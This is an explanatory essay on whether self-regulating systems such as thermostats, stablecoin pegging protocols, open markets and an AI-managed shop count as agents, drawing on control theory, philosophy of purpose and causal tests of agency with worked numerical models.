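# Whether a self-regulating market system is an agent, and what changes when no person steers it

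## The question, the terms and four test cases

A pegging protocol is a computer program that adjusts an interest rate to hold the market price of a digital token at a target, usually one US dollar. People borrow the token from the program at this rate and lock up other assets as security. The program checks the token's price repeatedly. When the token trades above a dollar, the program lowers the rate, so people borrow more tokens and sell them, and the extra supply pushes the price down. When the token trades below a dollar, the program raises the rate, so borrowers buy tokens to repay their loans, which pushes the price up.

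Curve's *Inside crvUSD Borrow Rate* describes this cycle for crvUSD, a token that users of the Curve trading and lending platform can borrow. Curve's *Monetary Policy Overview* gives the rule, which calculates the borrow rate from the token's price and a debt ratio. The software applies the rule at every user interaction, with no person choosing the particular rate.

Who, if anyone, is acting? The program changes the rate, but the rate affects the price only when somebody trades on it. The traders move the price, but they trade for profit or to get out of debt, and none of them needs to care whether the token is worth a dollar. The people who vote on the program's settings may care a good deal, but they did not choose this morning's rate. One might answer that the program and its market act together as one thing, or that nothing here acts at all, just as nothing acts when water finds its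 level. Reflexer's *FAQ*, a guide for users of a similar token named RAI, defines one key price as the price "the protocol wants RAI to have". Control theory, the philosophy of action, economics and company law all bear on whether "wants" is shorthand or literally true.

### The vocabulary of feedback

Control engineers have settled terms for such arrangements. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook, defines feedback as two or more systems influencing each other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when that cycle is broken. A toaster runs in open loop because it heats for the time set on the dial, whatever the colour of the bread. A driver watching the road steers in closed loop because steering changes what the driver sees, which then affects how the driver steers.

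In a closed feedback loop, the *controller* is the part that turns a measured error into an action, such as the cruise control unit that opens the throttle when a car runs slow. The *controlled process* is whatever the controller acts on, such as the air and food in an oven. The *set-point* is the value at which the controller should hold the measured quantity, such as the number on a refrigerator's dial. A *disturbance* is a change from outside the loop that pushes the quantity away from the set-point, as when someone opens a window in a heated room in January.

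In the pegging protocol, the controller is the rate rule, the set-point is one dollar, and the controlled process is a market of people. This process is odd by engineering standards because borrowers, unlike the air in an oven with a thermostat, can read the rule that controls them and plan around it.

A set-point need not be a single fixed number. Zhao, Ching and Wong (2026), in *Design an Algorithmic Stablecoin based on a Predictive PID Controller*, propose a token whose controller adjusts supply and counts no error so long as the price stays between 0.997 and 1.003. In RAI the set-point moves. Reflexer's guide works through a case in which ether, the cryptocurrency that secures RAI loans, doubles from $500 to $1,000. Borrowers can now borrow more, so they create RAI and sell it, and its market price drops from $5 to $4. The program responds by raising its own internal target, the redemption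 price, a little every second. By the time that target reaches $5.10, borrowers can see their debts growing dearer. They buy RAI to close their loans, and the market price meets the redemption price at $5.20. Strohmeyer, Vishwanath and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Improving DeFi Mechanisms with Dynamic Games and Optimal Control*, write the rule as

$$\delta\alpha_t = K_p(\alpha_t - p_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the redemption price, $p_t$ the market price, $\delta\alpha_t$ the rate at which the redemption price changes, and $K_p$ a constant that fixes how strongly the program responds. What this loop holds steady is the agreement between two prices, and not any particular number of dollars.

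Feedback is *negative* when the response opposes the change that caused it, as sweating cools an overheated body. It is *positive*, which here does not mean good, when the response amplifies the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl. Strohmeyer and colleagues describe a market version, the deleveraging spiral, in DAI, an older token that is also backed by loans against cryptocurrency. When the collateral loses value fast, many borrowers face liquidation at once and rush to buy back the tokens they owe. This drives up the token's price, which makes repayment more expensive for everyone still in debt.

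Negative feedback doesn't guarantee stability either. Someone under an unfamiliar shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change for some seconds, turns it further, and is then scalded. The correction was in the right direction but came too strong and too late. Designers choose how strongly a controller responds and what it responds to. A controller that responds only to the present error can settle short of its target, as a car on cruise control may climb a long hill slightly below its set speed. Making the controller also respond to the sum of past errors fixes this, because the sum keeps growing until the error is gone. Reflexer announced this addition to RAI's controller on its community forum, with settings under which a constant error would double the response in 90 days.

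*Agent* has no comparably settled meaning. A neutral definition is "a system that acts for a goal of its own", but nearly every word of that is open to dispute, including "system". Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that one has to pick out an entity before one can consistently attribute a series of actions and perceptions to it. If the entity is the program alone, the traders are part of its surroundings, but if it is the program and the market together, the trades are internal events.

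"Of its own" is no easier to define. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, distinguish autonomy in means, where a system finds its own way to a goal that somebody gave it, from autonomy in ends, where it generates the goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities, including representation, goal-directedness and learning, rather than looking for a single canonical definition. A system can have more or less of each capacity.

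### Four test cases

An account of agency has to settle whether very simple devices and large, diffuse systems count as agents. Its criteria may give sensible results for one and silly results for the other, so the four test cases cover the whole range.

A **thermostat** measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. People choose the temperature and can unplug the device, but it can run for weeks without their attention. Chai and Railton give a simpler device, a motion-sensitive light switch, as an example of the barest kind of agency. Its lamp does not affect the motion that triggered it, whereas the heating changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next.

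The **pegging protocol** measures the token's price and adjusts the borrowing rate by a rule. Borrowers and holders make up the controlled process, without which the rate would have no effect, and voters can rewrite the rule. In a December vote, Curve's DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, in which members vote on changes to the software) cut the base rate by 10 per cent and raised another setting from 0.20 to 0.2667, to make the borrowing rate swing less. Curve's *Smoothing crvUSD Borrow Rates* reports a further approved change. Between votes the program follows a *fixed rule*, which stays the same even if traders start to respond to it differently.

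An **open market as a whole** has no central sensor and no obvious set-point. Suppose frost ruins part of the coffee harvest. The price rises, cafés buy less, growers elsewhere plant more, and in time the price comes part of the way back. Each trader measures something, chiefly the price and their own costs, and acts by buying or selling, so people carry out every step of the loop. But nobody has stored a right price for coffee, and no part of the market compares the actual price with one. The market is also the process that the pegging protocol controls, so the same traders can be the thing controlled in one case and a candidate controller in another.

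A **software-managed company** is a legal entity whose business decisions an AI system makes. The industry calls such a system an "AI agent", whether or not it is an agent in the sense this report examines. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop for which the start-up Andon Labs signed the lease and then gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and an instruction to run the business. Luna's inputs include messages from the staff, and its actions include choosing the stock and approving time off. The shop is not a pure case, but it still shows the structure. The founders set the goal, employees open the doors and fill the shelves, and researchers evaluate the messages. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that a draft Delaware law would go further and allow a company with an AI manager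 and no directors or employees.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of automated markets and companies often conflate whether the system is an agent, whether it regulates itself, and whether people can still steer it. They proceed as though a system that needs no human intervention must be pursuing a goal or must be beyond human control.

Ordinary examples show that agency, self-regulation and freedom from outside steering are separate properties. A driver who shuts her eyes for five seconds is still an agent, though her steering has become open loop. A pond with an overflow regulates its own level, because it drains faster as the water rises, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. An employee is an agent whom an employer can steer. No one can steer a lorry that rolls downhill without brakes, yet it is neither an agent nor self-regulating.

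The same gaps appear in the test cases. Suppose the members who control a pegging protocol permanently give up the power to change its settings. Reflexer has said it wants to move RAI in this direction, "to progressively remove control". The day after the members gave up that power, the program would compute the same rate from a given price as it did the day before. *Human steering*, people's power to change what a system does, what it aims at, or whether it runs, would have shrunk, but the loop would be unchanged. It would be surprising, at least at first sight, if that alone had turned the program into an agent.

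Automation does not guarantee regulation either. TerraUSD was a token with an automatic mechanism for staying at one dollar. According to Zhao and colleagues, it reached a market value of over $60 billion in 15 months, then lost more than 90 per cent of it within seven days. Luna's only directive was to turn its money into a profitable business, but Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it was down $62,000 after four months. Whether or not Luna is an agent, the shop was not meeting its target, and Andon Labs could still step in.

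People can steer a system at more than one level. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Closed Loop Control* distinguishes loops that run entirely through a human body, such as walking; loops with a human in them, such as adjusting the shower; and automatic loops, such as a thermostat. An automatic loop runs without a person's moment-to-moment involvement, but someone may still be able to change its setting or shut it down. RAI has a shutdown procedure, "global settlement", that lets users redeem the assets behind the token.

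### What depends on the answers

People can predict a program that follows a fixed rule by reading the rule. Curve's documentation gives borrowers a shortcut. One constant in the formula, sigma, is roughly how long a borrower takes to pay, through higher interest, for the token's current shortfall below a dollar. A borrower who can get the base rate elsewhere and expects the shortfall to last can compare sigma with the planned length of the loan to decide whether to leave.

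A system that pursues a goal flexibly has to be predicted differently, by working out what would serve its goal and expecting it to do that, even if it has never done so before. The controller that Strohmeyer and colleagues propose as an improvement on RAI's is closer to this kind of system. It forecasts demand, models how borrowers will respond, chooses the series of changes that best keeps the forecast price near the target without large jumps, makes the first change, and then solves the problem again. We can predict its next change better if we know what it minimises than if we only have a list of its past changes.

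The place to intervene also differs. When crvUSD's borrowing rate swung too sharply, Curve traced most of the trouble to the debt ratio in the formula, which new lending channels outside the usual loop had unsettled, so the natural remedy was to change a setting. A market as a whole has no such setting, so a government that dislikes the outcome has to change the taxes, rules or information that traders face. If a system can find a new route whenever someone blocks the old one, changing its goal or stopping it makes more sense than blocking routes one by one.

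Responsibility for harm is harder to assign in some of these cases than in others. When a thermostat fails and the pipes freeze, the maker, the installer and the owner may dispute who should pay, but nobody holds the thermostat responsible. Responsibility for losses in a pegging protocol is less clear, because programmers, voters and traders all contributed and none of them chose the rate on the day of the losses. The dispute over the software-managed company has already begun. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports legal scholars' doubts about who would answer for harm under the Delaware proposal. Deciding that a system is an agent would not by itself settle such disputes. Small children are agents, but courts do not treat them as they treat adults, and courts hold companies liable without first deciding whether a company has goals of its own.

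One of the main views of agency is that goal-seeking feedback is enough. Others test a system from outside, by asking whether it would behave differently if its actions had different consequences, or whether an observer predicts it better by crediting it with goals. A more demanding view reserves agency for systems that maintain themselves, as living things do. Theorists of *group agents* look for an organisation that holds judgments and aims as a unit, distinct from those of its members. The economist Friedrich Hayek saw the market as a *spontaneous order*, a pattern that arises from many people's actions and serves no single purpose.

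## The view that goal-seeking feedback makes an agent

The claim that goal-seeking feedback is enough for agency descends from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which tried to make "purpose" respectable in science again. Scientists had come to distrust the word because explaining an event by its purpose seemed to let something in the future cause something in the present. Feedback avoids this problem by explaining goal-seeking through present causes. For example, a target-seeking torpedo turns because of the gap between its present course and the ship's present position.

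They studied objects only through their inputs and outputs, leaving inner structure aside. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy for its own movement, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* when it is controlled by feedback, meaning that the remaining error guides the movement as it goes on. A clock moves in an orderly way and was designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its hands are not moving towards any final state. A frog's snap at a fly has a purpose but no feedback, because it is over before the frog could see a miss.

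The phrase "may interpret" seems to allow too much, and they admitted that it was vague. They began their defence with human action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses a goal, getting the glass to their lips, and the right muscles contract without any separate decision. They argued that purpose in such a case is a physiological fact, not an observer's invention.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence was that machines and people can fail in much the same way. A machine that chases a moving light and reacts too strongly will overshoot, get a stronger signal from the other side, and swing back further, until its widening oscillations miss the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, show no obvious trouble at rest. But when one of them lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth,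 and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This was a hypothesis based on an analogy, and they did no new experiment to test it. Still, the account's ability to predict how purposeful behaviour will go wrong in both machines and people counts in its favour.

The paper is about purpose and does not define an agent. A view of agency follows from it only if we add the premise that whatever acts for a purpose is an agent. This view is attractive because anyone can test whether a system qualifies by pushing it off course and watching whether it comes back, without first settling what a mind is.

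### Are purposes now too cheap?

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought that these definitions made far too many things purposeful. He observed that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a static object behaves whenever other things move around it. By this definition, a milestone behaves when a lorry passes it. The definition of a goal has the same problem. It requires a "definite correlation" with another object, but the 1943 paper never defines correlation, and Taylor noted that the word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A boulder that rolls down a hill and stops against a wall stands in such a relation to the wall, so it would count as having reached a goal.

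The boulder has no feedback, so it is not teleological under the 1943 classification. It is harder to answer Taylor's further argument that one cannot identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If we look only at what happens, any state in which the process ends up could count as its goal. Taylor's own account of purpose relied on desire and belief, though he used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it.

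Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to object to almost everything in their original paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, quotes one of their examples, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

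It is a good question, because the man in the road would dodge the same way in either case. But Taylor can accept that the car's path is excellent evidence of a purpose and still deny that the purpose consists in the path. There is more to find out about a human driver, such as whether he would brake if he saw he had the wrong man, or give up if he remembered his children. The two sides disagree about whether these further facts are part of having a purpose or only part of having a human one, and the example doesn't settle this.

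In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also conceded that purposeful behaviour can be *passive*, like the swing of a compass needle. The 1943 paper would have excluded the needle because it does not supply its own energy. Including it makes it even easier for something to count as having a purpose.

Later philosophers found that the problem is not limited to compasses. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* calls it the equilibrium problem. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel had said that goal-directed behaviour is plastic, meaning it reaches the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning it adjusts when something pushes it off course. A marble in a bowl passes both tests, because it returns to the bottom whichever side it is rolled up.

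Nagel tried to repair the definition, and Bedau tests several versions of the repair. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If there must be two independent *restoring* forces, an ordinary pendulum fails, but a steel one with a magnet under it passes. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes a mammal's kidneys and muscles, which together keep its blood at about 90 per cent water and respond to the blood without responding to each other. Nagel's last proposal was that the balance must come from the way the system is put together, so that taking the system apart destroys the balance. The marble in the bowl meets this condition too, because shattering the bowl destroys its balance. Bedau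 concludes that no purely descriptive condition is enough, and that an account of goals must include a claim about what is good.

The 1943 requirement that the system supply its own energy excludes the marble and the pendulum, but not a candle flame, which burns its own fuel and regains its height after a draught. Few people would credit a flame with a goal. The relevant difference seems to be that a thermostat has a part that compares the present state with a stored one, and a flame does not. But a defender of the view who relies on this difference must look inside the device, which the 1943 method avoided.

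### The pegging protocol in numbers

A small model shows what correction by error comes to in a market. Let the target price be 1.00 and write $p_t$ for the token's price at step $t$. The program measures the error

$$e_t = 1.00 - p_t$$

and changes the borrowing rate by $K e_t$. Traders respond, and the price moves by $b$ times the change in the rate. The next error is therefore

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - bK)\,e_t.$$

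(This formula sets the change in the rate, while Curve's sets its level, so the model describes the general type of system and not crvUSD itself.) $K$ is a number in the program, and $b$ describes the traders. If $K$ is 0.25 and $b$ is 2, then $bK$ is 0.5. At a price of 0.96, the error is 0.04, so the program raises the rate by 0.01, or one percentage point. Borrowers then buy enough tokens to raise the price by two cents, and the error halves at every step.

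If the program stays the same but the traders are jumpier, so that $b$ is 8.8 and $bK$ is 2.2, the same one-point rise lifts the price by almost nine cents, to 1.048. The program then cuts the rate, and the price falls further below the target than where it began. Each error is a fifth larger than the last and has the opposite sign. The right-hand column of the table shows the calmer traders again, with steady selling that takes one cent off the price at every step.

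| Step | $bK = 0.5$ | $bK = 2.2$ | $bK = 0.5$, steady selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 1.048 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.069 | 0.978 |
| In the long run | 1.000 | never settles | 0.980 |

The loop settles only if $bK$ lies between 0 and 2. Above 1, the price overshoots the target, and at exactly 2 it would bounce between 0.96 and 1.04 forever. If $b$ became negative, so that a higher rate pushed the price down, the same rule would drive the price away from the target.

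The middle column makes it hard to say where the purpose is. Rosenblueth and colleagues define teleological behaviour as behaviour under *negative* feedback, and they say that overshooting turns the feedback positive at some frequencies. On a strict reading, the program loses its purpose when traders grow nervous, although its code hasn't changed. Yet they also say that the purpose of the patient with the glass goes unfulfilled, which implies that he still has one. A defender can place the purpose in the controller, in which case the program has it whatever the traders do, or in the whole loop, including the traders, in which case it depends on their mood. The first option fits common sense better, because we want to say that a failing thermostat still has a goal it is failing to reach.

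The 1943 paper also ranks purposeful behaviour by how far ahead the animal or machine predicts. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Like the amoeba, the program in the model does not predict. The controller that Strohmeyer and colleagues propose is closer to the cat because it uses forecasts.

### What a regulator has to contain

Under steady selling the price stays at 0.98, much as the car on cruise control climbs a long hill below its set speed. At that price, the error of 0.02 raises the rate enough to lift the price by one cent, and the selling pushes it back down by the same amount. A larger $K$ narrows the gap, since the lasting error is 0.01 divided by $bK$. But $bK$ must stay below 2 for the price to be stable, so no stable setting brings the error under half a cent.

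Adding up past errors removes it. Let the program keep a running total $S_t$ of all errors so far, the present one included, and change the rate by $0.25\,e_t + 0.05\,S_t$. With $b = 2$, and the total starting from zero when the price is stuck at 0.98, the price goes to 0.982, 0.985, 0.988 and 0.990, and in the end it reaches 1.00. By then the error is zero and the total has come to rest at 0.10. Multiplied by 0.05 and by 2, that gives 0.01, which cancels the selling exactly. (The rate has to go on rising by half a point a step to do this. Real borrowers would not bear that for long, so the result holds in practice only while the pressure lasts a limited time.)

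The running total and the selling pressure both keep their value when nothing changes them. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) proves a general result of which this is the simplest case. A controller that brings the error to zero in the long run, even when the process changes slightly, must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. A constant disturbance requires one running total. If the selling grew by a tenth of a cent at each step, a single total would leave the price stuck at 0.99, and the program would also need a running total of the first total. A disturbance that rises and falls every week requires a part that can oscillate with a weekly period.

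The proof concerns linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect, and disturbances that follow a known type of equation and do not die away on their own. The clause about slight changes matters because a designer who knew that selling took one cent off the price and that $b$ was exactly 2 could add half a point to the rate at every step, without keeping a running total. But if $b$ fell to 1.8, the price would stay a little below 0.998. A running total would grow until it made up the difference.

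The total the program stores does not support the claim that the program now believes somebody is selling. A belief would at least have to be about one thing rather than another, and capable of being wrong about it. With $b$ at 1.8 and the selling unchanged, the total settles at about 0.111 instead of 0.10. It would settle at the same value if $b$ were still 2 and the selling were a ninth heavier. So the total doesn't distinguish heavier selling from less responsive traders, and the program uses it only to raise or lower the rate. The theorem establishes only that two patterns of change match.

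Conant and Ashby (1970) gave their theorem a bolder title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, each state of a system has a fixed probability, the regulator takes an action in response to the state, and state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, as measured by entropy, which grows as outcomes spread out. Suppose a regulator sometimes raises the rate under heavy selling and sometimes leaves it alone, and the two actions lead to different prices. Always taking the action that leads to the more common of these prices would make the outcomes less spread out. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions with different results in the same state, and the simplest optimal regulator has a single action for each state.

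A "model" here is just a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions. "Raise during selling, hold during calm, and cut during buying" is a model in this sense. If one action suited every state, always taking that action would be a model too. The set-up has no feedback loop, since the regulator responds to the state directly and acts once. A pegging protocol instead detects selling through a price that has already moved. Uniformity is also an odd standard of success, because a token that always traded at 0.50 would meet it as well as one that always traded at 1.00.

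Recent restatements of the theorem require more of the regulator and prove more about it. In John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the regulator must condense its observations into a memory before it learns which of many tasks it will face. To do well at all of them, it needs a memory that preserves how probable each state of the system is, given the observations. Such a memory is much closer to a belief, but the result depends on the variety of tasks, and a pegging protocol has only one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding beliefs and updating them. They add that the observer supplies this interpretation from outside and that the beliefs may be trivial.

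Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. If a system chooses nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of shifts in its environment, one can use its choices to reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what in that environment. The model is more accurate when the choices are closer to the best ones, a pattern Richens and Everitt confirmed in simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments. For simplicity, they assume that the decision does not influence the environment, as in labeling photographs. A pegging protocol exists to influence its environment, so the theorem does not cover it. The program also lacks the robustness the theorem assumes, since a change in $b$ alone ruined it.

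### The view applied to the four cases

A thermostat counts as an agent on this view, and so do simpler devices such as a toilet cistern. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that a float in the cistern sinks with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water then lifts the float, so the valve in a sense closes itself. Someone who finds it absurd to call a cistern an agent has a reason to reject the view. Its defenders can reply that the cistern is a very low-grade agent, with one goal and one way to pursue it.

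People chose the thermostat's goal, so one may ask in what sense the goal is the thermostat's own. Rosenblueth and colleagues call a homing torpedo intrinsically purposeful even though somebody else picked its target. On their view, a goal belongs to a system if correcting the error is part of how the system works. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that this is not enough for agency, because feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not how one target among several comes to matter or whether to act at all. His own minimum for agency, which he develops for AI assistants, adds perception, intent, constraint and a capacity to weigh what matters. He offers this list as a proposal and reports no experiments to support it. But the gap he points to is real, since a thermostat goes on heating a house when nobody is there.

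The **pegging protocol** also qualifies, in one way more clearly than the thermostat, because its target and error are explicit quantities in the code. The requirement of active behaviour is harder to meet. The 1943 paper counts a soaring bird as passive because the bird controls energy that stays outside it, and the protocol similarly moves the price with other people's money. But energy is a poor criterion in a market, and a defender of this view would do better to drop that requirement here and rely on the stored target.

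On this view, whether a **software-managed company** is an agent depends on whether its losses change what it does. The San Francisco shop lost money, but it could still have a purpose, just as the patient who spills the water does. If poor sales lead Luna to order different stock or change the prices, the shop's behaviour is teleological in the 1943 sense, and probably predictive, because stocking a shop means guessing what people will buy. If Luna would have placed the same orders whatever the takings, the shop has an instruction to make a profit but no feedback towards one.

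The open market as a whole is the hard case. The price of coffee recovers from a frost by different routes and from different starting points, as Nagel's tests require, but nothing in the market stores a target for that price. Each seller has targets for her own stock and income, and lowers her price when sacks go unsold. Thousands of these feedback loops, each with its own set-point, together determine where the overall price settles. The market therefore looks more like the marble than the thermostat, with the traders' purposes in place of gravity.

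Economists have seen agency at more than one level. Davis, in *The emergence of agent-based modeling in economics*, takes up Herbert Simon's advice to study adaptive systems through feedback and homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady), and describes firms as agents made up of agents. He contrasts this with Philip Mirowski's view that the automata are market formats, the sets of rules by which particular markets run. An auction with written rules is a better candidate for an agent than "the coffee market", because its rules and what they act on can be identified. But a rule that matches the highest bid with the lowest offer contains no target price either. Hayek knew the cybernetic idea and, according to Lewis (2016), used negative feedback to explain purposeful human action, though he denied that the market order has a purpose. Wiener denied that markets regulate themselves.

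A defender might say that the market's goal is a balance between the coffee on offer and the coffee people want, rather than a price, and that the shortage is the error. This fits the fact that prices tend to rise in a shortage. But an economist calculates the total shortage afterwards, and no trader needs to know it in order to act. Under the 1943 method, which judges a system only from outside, this makes no difference and the market has a purpose, but so does the candle flame. Requiring a measured error and a stored target excludes both the market and the flame, but applying that test means looking inside the system.

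Taylor's complaint also has some force here. Suppose coffee cost $2 a pound before the frost, jumped to $3, and settled at $2.40 because many trees had died. One observer may say that the market missed its goal by 40 cents, and another that its goal is now $2.40. The market has no dial they could read to settle the matter, as a thermostat does.

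## Two outside tests: changed consequences and better prediction

A thermostat's target is easy to find, but a coffee market has none, and nobody can point to where a driver's brain stores hers, so it would help to have a way of recognising agents without looking inside them. A marble in a bowl returns to the centre after a push, so returning after a push isn't enough to show that something is an agent. If someone turns the bowl over and sets the marble on top, the marble still rolls downhill, even though that now takes it away from the centre. But a mouse whose usual path to the cheese now led to a cat would take a different path once it had found out.

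*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a causal test on this difference. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule for what a system does in each situation. A firm passes, because it would set a different price if it knew its customers cared more about price. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Miehling and colleagues use the same definition for what they call functional agency, which concerns how a system behaves, not whether it experiences anything.

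### Finding a decision by experiment

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and a mouse that chooses left gets it 30 per cent of the time.

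Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable (the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese) with a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism behind its choice, the slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism behind its position, and the likely place of the cheese is the mechanism behind the reward. The experiment changes the slipperiness of the ice or the likely place of the cheese and checks whether the decision rule changes too. If the ice now carries the mouse to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so a mouse that knows this goes left because it will probably slip to the right.

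The mouse must be able to learn about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new ice in place over many trials and waits for the mouse's rule to stop changing before examining it. Shoving the mouse sideways in a single trial would reveal nothing about its rule.

The full procedure begins by mapping which variables affect which. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of the two and checks whether the other responds, then repeats this for every pair, including mechanisms. Further experiments identify the decisions and the goals. If the mouse lands on the same square whatever it chooses, an agent would stop adjusting its choice because it has nothing to gain. This shows that it had been adjusting its choice for the sake of what followed. If instead the mouse gets the cheese, or doesn't, regardless of where it stands, it stops caring about the ice, so its position mattered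 only as a means. The mouse cares about the cheese even though nothing further follows from it, so the procedure labels the cheese as the goal and the choice as the decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents respond to every change with the best available policy, which real mice don't do. Another is that only decisions adapt to their consequences in this way. So the theorem guarantees that the experiments will find the agents if only agents adapt for the sake of consequences. It cannot prove that agency consists in adapting this way, so that has to be taken as a definition.

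The definition is attractive mainly because it excludes lucky successes. The rock in the pipe, the marble and the candle flame all reach or keep a steady state, but none of them would change its behaviour if that behaviour stopped producing that state.

### Reversing the traders

In the numerical model of the pegging protocol, the program raises the borrowing rate by a quarter of the error, and each extra percentage point raises the token's price by two cents ($K = 0.25$, $b = 2$). But holders might come to think that the token must be in trouble if the program has to charge such a high rate to keep it at a dollar. If they sell for that reason, each extra point lowers the price by two cents instead, so $b = -2$.

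Under the fixed rule, the program still raises the rate by one point when the price is 0.96. The price then falls to 0.94, so the error grows from 0.04 to 0.06. The program responds by raising the rate by a point and a half, and the error grows to 0.09. Each adjustment now increases the error by 50% instead of halving it as before.

A *learning controller* could check how the price moved after its last rate change. It raised the rate by a point and the price fell by two cents, so it estimates that higher rates now lower the price and reverses the sign of its rule. At a price of 0.94, it cuts the rate by a point and a half instead of raising it, and the price recovers.

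| Step | Fixed rule | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 0.985 |

The fixed rule fails the causal test and the learning controller passes it, at least for this change. But a single step is weak evidence. If $b$ were still 2 and a burst of selling lowered the price by four cents during that step, the price would also end at 0.94. The controller would then reverse a correct rule, and its cut would push the price down further. A better version would make several small trial changes before reversing anything. The extra steps would not make the controller fail the test, because Kenton and colleagues look at a policy after the learning has settled.

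The controller must also keep its rule unchanged when the rate has no effect on the price. A crude learner that treated every chance movement of the price as an effect of its own last move would keep reversing itself, and those changes to its rule would not be responses to the actual consequences of its moves.

One may object that a programmer could make a controller pass the test by adding a line or two of code. "If the price moves the wrong way, reverse the rule" is itself a fixed rule. If traders panicked at any reversal, the learning controller would still reverse whenever the price moved the wrong way, and each reversal would make matters worse, much as each rise did under the simpler rule. Only a controller that learned about the effects of its own learning could cope with that, and someone could invent a further change that it couldn't handle. People have the same limit, since there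 are surely changes in the world that none of us would ever work out.

A system passes the test over some range of changes, and a wider range is more impressive. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models likewise concerns systems that choose well under a large range of shifts. The forecasting controller that Strohmeyer and colleagues propose would still work after the reversal only if it revised its model of borrowers when the borrowers changed. With a fixed model, it would plan several wrong moves in advance.

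### Who adapts when the rule is fixed?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The training process adapts to its environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not.

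The fixed pegging protocol is like the thermostat. It doesn't adapt, but its designers would have written the opposite rule if traders sold when rates rose. It is less clear whether the agent is the designers alone or the designers and the protocol together. The combination passes the test only because the designers do. By the same reasoning, a man and his umbrella together would be an agent, since he would leave it at home if umbrellas attracted rain, even though the umbrella contributes nothing to the adapting. It seems more accurate to call the designers the agent and the protocol the means by which their decision affects the price.

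The creation process still matters when explaining what a system does. To explain why a thermostat in an empty house keeps the room at 20 degrees, rather than at another temperature or none, we have to mention the people who made it and set it. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This fits the protocol well, since people chose its rule deliberately, even though the program cannot revise it.

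The protocol also differs from an ordinary thermostat because its makers are still involved. When crvUSD's borrowing rate swung too much, members voted to change the settings. The system made up of the program and its voters therefore adapts while the program is running, but only as fast as members can vote. That might be too slow to help if the price fell as fast as it does in the table.

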